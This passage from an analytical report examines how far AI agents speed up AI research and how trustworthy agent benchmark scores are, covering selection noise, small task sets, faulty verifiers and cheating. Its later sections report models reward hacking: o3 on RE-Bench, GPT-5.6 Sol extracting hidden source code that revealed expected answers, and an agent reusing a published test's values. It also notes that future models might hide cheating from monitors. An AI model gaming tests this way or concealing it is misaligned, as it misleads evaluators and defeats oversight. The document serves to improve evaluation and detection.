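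The size of a speedup also depends on how slow the starting code was. After people had made the NanoGPT speedrun 31 times as fast, agents found only small further improvements. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 on a single task in 11 months is too large to dismiss, and under either assumption the newer model did several times as much useful work.

Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and no outsider has checked the figures. Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments are the closest independent evidence. Anthropic's models did best there too. This supports the claim that they are good at this kind of optimisation, but it does not confirm the figure of 52.

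### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures agents on its staff's ordinary work instead of a fixed test. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

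A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents still failed at or needed help with about 65% of these longer tasks in October.

The rate also varied a lot by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's detailed breakdown with broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, so some rows may overlap.

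| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Agents were much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one. An agent monitoring a run mostly has to notice when something looks wrong. Launching one requires getting the data, settings and machines all right, and a mistake in any of them can waste the run.

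OpenAI itself estimated how long each task would take and whether the agent succeeded, and no outsider has checked these estimates. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they mostly choose work that suits an agent, the rates are higher than they would be for all research tasks. If they give agents harder work as the models improve, the rise since March understates the progress. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix, so some apparent successes may have needed more human time later.

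METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, offers an outside comparison. METR (2026) estimated it for GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Even the lowest estimate, which METR considers very uncertain, is several times the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time, perhaps because METR's tasks have clearer goals than everyday research.

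### From faster tasks to faster research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements can be accurate even if Epoch is right that agents can't yet automate AI research. Anthropic's task, like most of RE-Bench, has a fixed goal and gives feedback within minutes. InnovationEval also has a fixed goal, but testing each idea takes a reinforcement-learning run, and the agent has to decide which of many possible ideas is worth testing. In the Princeton case studies, the agent even had to decide what would count as a good result.

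Success on separate tasks also doesn't imply success on a whole project. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each one, it completes all five without help about 0.5% of the time (0.35^5). This estimate assumes that tasks are independent and that the agent can't retry, but having a person fix each failure as it happens makes a far bigger difference than either assumption. With that help, the agent can save its developer a lot of time, even though it would almost always fail to complete the project alone, as in the tests by Epoch and Princeton.

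It is also possible to speed up many tasks without speeding up research very much. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Agents that do 30% of the work 50 times as fast make the whole project only 1.4 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to take over at least half the work, even if they did it instantly. Help Net Security notes that tasks that resist automation make up a growing share of researchers' work, and that a shortage of computing power could become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink.

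Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration of AI development and did not find one, despite the large gains on its training-code task. A survey at OpenAI suggests an effect of similar size. Researchers were asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies they believed that 60% of the staff with agents could do as much as the whole team without them, a speed-up of about 1.7. This is only a rough guide, because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

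Other internal figures measure how much agents do rather than what they achieve. By October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of model calls a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. TechRadar points out that none of this shows that science is moving faster.

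The companies' accounts also differ on how much people still decide. At OpenAI, agents rarely did high-level planning, and people set the priorities. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. That percentage doesn't measure how important each decision is, however. A person who makes one decision in 20 may still choose the research question, and the Princeton agents did worst at decisions of that kind.

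In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. Carrying out a company's post-training process for an existing model family is substantial engineering, but it differs from inventing a better process, which Sol attempted in InnovationEval with little success.

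Newer models have not clearly met a human standard in general office work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

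## How far the scores can be trusted

Most of these benchmark scores are single numbers, often from a single run. Four things can make them misleading: choosing the best of many noisy results, testing on too few tasks, faults in the verifier, and cheating.

### The best of ten equal tries

Many of the benchmarks score an agent by its best try, which is partly luck, just as the highest of ten dice rolls is nearly always a five or a six. If the scores follow the same bell curve, the best one exceeds the mean by an average amount that depends only on the number of tries and the standard deviation (the typical distance of a single score from the mean).

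| Tries | Average lead of the best over the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The ten random selections that Kang and colleagues tested on Curation-Bench fit this closely. Their scores averaged 31.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best should have been about

31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 32.4

The score was 32.5, although nobody had put any thought into choosing the data. An agent that gets ten iterations should therefore have to beat 32.5, not 31.9.

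| Agent | Score | Lead over the average random run | Lead over the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 33.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 33.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B in OpenHands | 33.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands | 32.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Kang and colleagues make the stricter comparison on this task, but for larger training sets they compare the agents with an average random run. Random runs with 50,000 examples averaged 33.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten such runs would score about 33.7, which would reduce Codex's lead from 0.6 to about 0.3.

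The agents' data was better than random. In the published Claude Code session, the ten policies averaged 33.1, higher than the best random draw. It is less clear that the agent improved on its first idea. Its ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.53, and ten equally good policies with that spread would give a best score of about 33.9, slightly above the session's actual best of 33.7. For the published Codex session, the same calculation gives 33.6, and the actual best was 33.5. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between policies. But when Codex reran one of its better policies with a new seed, the score fell from 33.27 to 32.40, so noise could explain most of the spread.

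The remedy is to retrain the winning policy on seeds not used in the search and report the average. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of five has a standard error of 0.13, and five is half as many training runs as the search used. LESS, the specialised selection method, has a score of 33.6 averaged over three runs, while Claude Code's 33.7 is an average of the best score from each session. A retest would probably lower Claude Code's score and leave LESS's about the same.

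To counter agents that search for lucky seeds, Kang and colleagues suggest fixed seeds and paired comparisons. Both policies in a pair train with the same seed, so some of the luck affects both and cancels out. Prime Intellect already requires eight runs on fixed seeds before an agent can claim a speedrun record.

New seeds don't help if the agent has fitted its data to the test, as it can on RSIBench-Data, where the search and the official score use the same tasks. The remedy is hidden test questions, which Kang and colleagues also recommend.

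Outsiders often can't check for lucky selection. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research. They found released code for 83% of them, but found the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### What 100 tasks can tell apart

A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

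√(p(1 − p) / n)

Meng and colleagues tested models on 100 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on Opus 4.8's data fixed 46% of them, so the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 points. Its success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be between 36% and 56%.

GPT-5.6 Terra's data gave 42%. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their squared standard errors, so the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. More than half the time, two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points.

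Both models faced the same 100 bugs, so their scores aren't independent, which usually makes a comparison more precise. But even in the most favourable case, where the first model fixed every bug the second did plus four more, the difference could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, the same model would fix all four bugs on which they differed with probability 2 × 0.5^4, or one in eight.

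Here is the same calculation for several of Meng and colleagues' results, assuming the scores are independent. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before ruling out chance.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Opus 4.8 and untrained | 34 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench: GPT-5.6 Sol and untrained | 19.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
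| SWE-bench Verified: Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond: GPT-5.6 Sol and untrained | 4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | 7.0 | 0.6 |

AIME scores need more careful reading because the test has only 30 problems, each of which every model attempts four times. Treating the 120 attempts as separate problems gives GPT-5.6 Sol's 53.3% a standard error of 4.6 points. But if a model tends to solve each problem either every time or never, the repeats add almost no information and the standard error is closer to 9.1 points. Either way, Sol's lead of about 4 points over Sonnet 5 could be due to chance.

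More tasks would help, but detecting a small gap takes a lot of them. For a difference between 46% and 42% to reach two standard errors, each model would have to attempt about 1,230 bugs, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

These standard errors also leave out the largest source of uncertainty about the agents, which is variation between runs. They measure how precisely Meng and colleagues tested one finished model, but a second run of the same agent would produce a different dataset and a different model. Each agent was run only once per test, so the effect on the score is unknown. The large gains over the untrained model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are well supported, but most of the rankings between agents are not.

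Results on the other benchmarks follow a similar pattern:

- On MLE-bench, the rise from 16.9% to 76.0% of competitions between 2024 and 2026 is about nine standard errors.
- On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2 is clearly better than Opus 4.6's 23.2, but its lead over Opus 4.8's 32.9 could come from a few failed runs on a single test.
- On TRACES, GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 4.8 by 0.013, and two or three failed filtering submissions would account for that.
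- In the speedrun, Fable 5's lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 after 24 hours is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of one model, but its lead of 224 over GPT-5.5 is solid.

Cost is one reason so many agents get only one run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to evaluate agents on nine benchmarks, with a single run for each combination of model and harness. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, and a benchmark's designers could spend the savings on repeat runs.

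In Ndzomga's experiments, reduced sets of tasks preserved agents' rankings much better than their absolute scores. Even for agents with unfamiliar harnesses, the best method of selecting tasks put 90% of agent pairs in the same order as the full benchmark did. The other 10% are presumably mostly pairs with similar scores, which leaderboard readers tend to argue about. The full benchmark's order is also only an estimate of which agents are better.

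### When the verifier is wrong

Repeating a test won't correct the score if the verifier makes the same mistake each time. Designers normally check a verifier by confirming that it passes a reference solution. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how this check can miss a fault. If the verifier and the reference solution contain the same mistake, the reference passes and every correct answer fails.

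Suppose a task defines a kilobyte as 1,024 bytes and asks for the size of some files in kilobytes, but the designer's solution and verifier both divide by 1,000. An agent that follows the instructions fails every time, so the task looks very hard. The K2 team found that mistakes shared by the solution and verifier were the leading cause of tasks wrongly showing no successes in four attempts.

The remedy is an independent check. When the K2 team turned published machine-learning proofs into tasks, it compared the reference answers with the theorem in the original paper. It also had one agent attempt each task from its text alone and report anything missing or ambiguous, while another tried to pass the verifier without doing the derivation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models to examine tasks that no attempt had solved and decide whether each was hard, unclear,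 broken or wrongly graded. A similar examination would help with the deduplication task in TRACES, where every agent did badly and nobody outside Apodex can tell why.

Designers can also test a verifier on answers whose correct grade they already know. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark that uses professional engineering software, required each verifier to accept the reference solution, accept other valid solutions where a task had several, and reject deliberately flawed ones. After repairs, the verifiers accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample and all 40 alternatives, and rejected all 42 flawed submissions. However, these flawed submissions were easier to reject than almost correct ones would have been, because half were empty and the other half reported results without delivering any files.

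Even a low error rate matters when agents rarely succeed. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a comparison with human labels showed that the verifier accepted 2% of invalid answers and rejected 2% of valid ones. If an agent truly solves a share a of the tasks, the verifier will report

0.98a + 0.02(1 − a)

The best model tested scored 22.8% on the full set, which corresponds to a true solve rate of 21.7%, so the test errors barely affect its score. But an agent that truly solves 1% of the tasks would score about 3%, and two-thirds of its passes would be false. On SWE-bench Pro, the models trained by three of the four RSIBench-Data agents scored between 1% and 4%. If that benchmark's tests were wrong as often, we could learn very little from those scores.

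A verifier can also work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. Removing every duplicate earns full marks in TRACES, although deduplication can make a model worse. The risk grows as an agent or a training run optimizes the score more heavily. In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small neural network learned from a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the verifier accepted kept rising, while the share that were correct eventually fell.

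Invented numbers show how both can happen at once. At first the verifier accepts 40% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 28% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 80%, but 70% of those are wrong, so only 24% are correct. The score has doubled while real performance has dropped, and the drop can't be detected from the score alone. In the simulations, exact checks on a larger share of the wrongly accepted answers reduced their number. Real auditors make mistakes, so they would catch fewer of these answers.

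Prior knowledge is a different kind of problem, because the verifier scores the result correctly but the score doesn't show whether the agent worked it out or remembered it. The problem extends beyond InnovationEval, since most tasks in this field come from public papers, datasets and code. Curation-Bench, for instance, uses a well-known data pool, and an agent may have read papers about which parts of it are most useful. So far, agents given a published method have often failed to make it work, but prior knowledge will help them more as they get better at implementing what they know. The other benchmarks will therefore also need a steady supply of tasks based on newer work.

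### Cheating

In 2025, METR reported that frontier models were reward hacking on RE-Bench. OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with under 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. RE-Bench agents can usually see how the scoring works, which makes shortcuts easier to find.

Best-of-k scoring makes this worse, because a single undetected cheat can become the official result. If an agent cheats in 30% of its runs on a task, there is a 99.7% chance that it cheats in at least one of 16 runs.

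An agent can pass a task undeservedly without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate reward hacking from cases where a weak verifier accepts inadequate work. Neither kind of pass is evidence of skill, but only reward hacking is evidence about the agent's honesty. In one case of deliberate hacking, the agent looked up the published version of the exact test it had to write and reused its expected values.

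Researchers usually look for cheating with a language-model judge, as on PostTrainBench. The K2 team audited 500 passing runs in this area and flagged 24 (4.8%), spread over 10 of 89 tasks. When cheating is this rare, false alarms can make up a large share of the flagged runs. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs would produce about ten false alarms in 500 runs.

Where possible, preventing hacks is more reliable than detecting them. The Beam developers graded each submission in a separate environment, so the model couldn't carry changes from its workspace into the grader, and they removed project history that might reveal the answer. A judge then examined the submissions that passed, and any it identified as hacks earned no reward.

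### Three ways to count it

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much an agent's score can depend on how evaluators handle cheating once a judge detects it. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

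These are METR's three estimates of Sol's time horizon, with their uncertainty:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three use the same runs. This is partly because there are few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few cheated attempts can change the estimate substantially. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that discarding those attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

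METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review.

An agent's score depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats on 20. Its score is 60% if the cheating attempts count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% (40 out of 80) if they are discarded.

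If the judge made no mistakes, the agent's score without cheating would be between 40% and 60%. The 50% figure is right only if the 20 discarded tasks were about as hard for the agent as the other 80. Agents may well cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise do. If this agent would have failed all 20 without cheating, its honest score would be 40%, and discarding those attempts would have raised its score by 10 points.

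Counting cheating as failure removes the reward for it and is closest to what an employer would want, since a faked result is useless. But it understates ability when an agent cheats on tasks it could have done properly. That matters for safety testing, where a low score might wrongly reassure people about what a model can do. Honest runs that are wrongly flagged as cheating also count as failures.

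Voiding the whole attempt is harsher still, because the agent loses credit for any honest work in it. PostTrainBench gives a voided run the untrained model's score, and hard gates in TRACES void the episode. This is the strongest deterrent to cheating, but it makes average scores hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that the agent trains models badly or that it trains them well and sometimes breaks the rules. Reporting the share of voided runs alongside the average for the rest would distinguish these cases, although the tasks left in that average may be the easier ones.

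If the budget allows, fixing the loophole and rerunning the task is better than guessing at the missing result, though the agent may find another loophole. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so stating the rules more clearly might reduce cheating.

All of these methods depend on detecting the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. A future model with a lower detected rate of cheating might be more honest, or better at hiding it.
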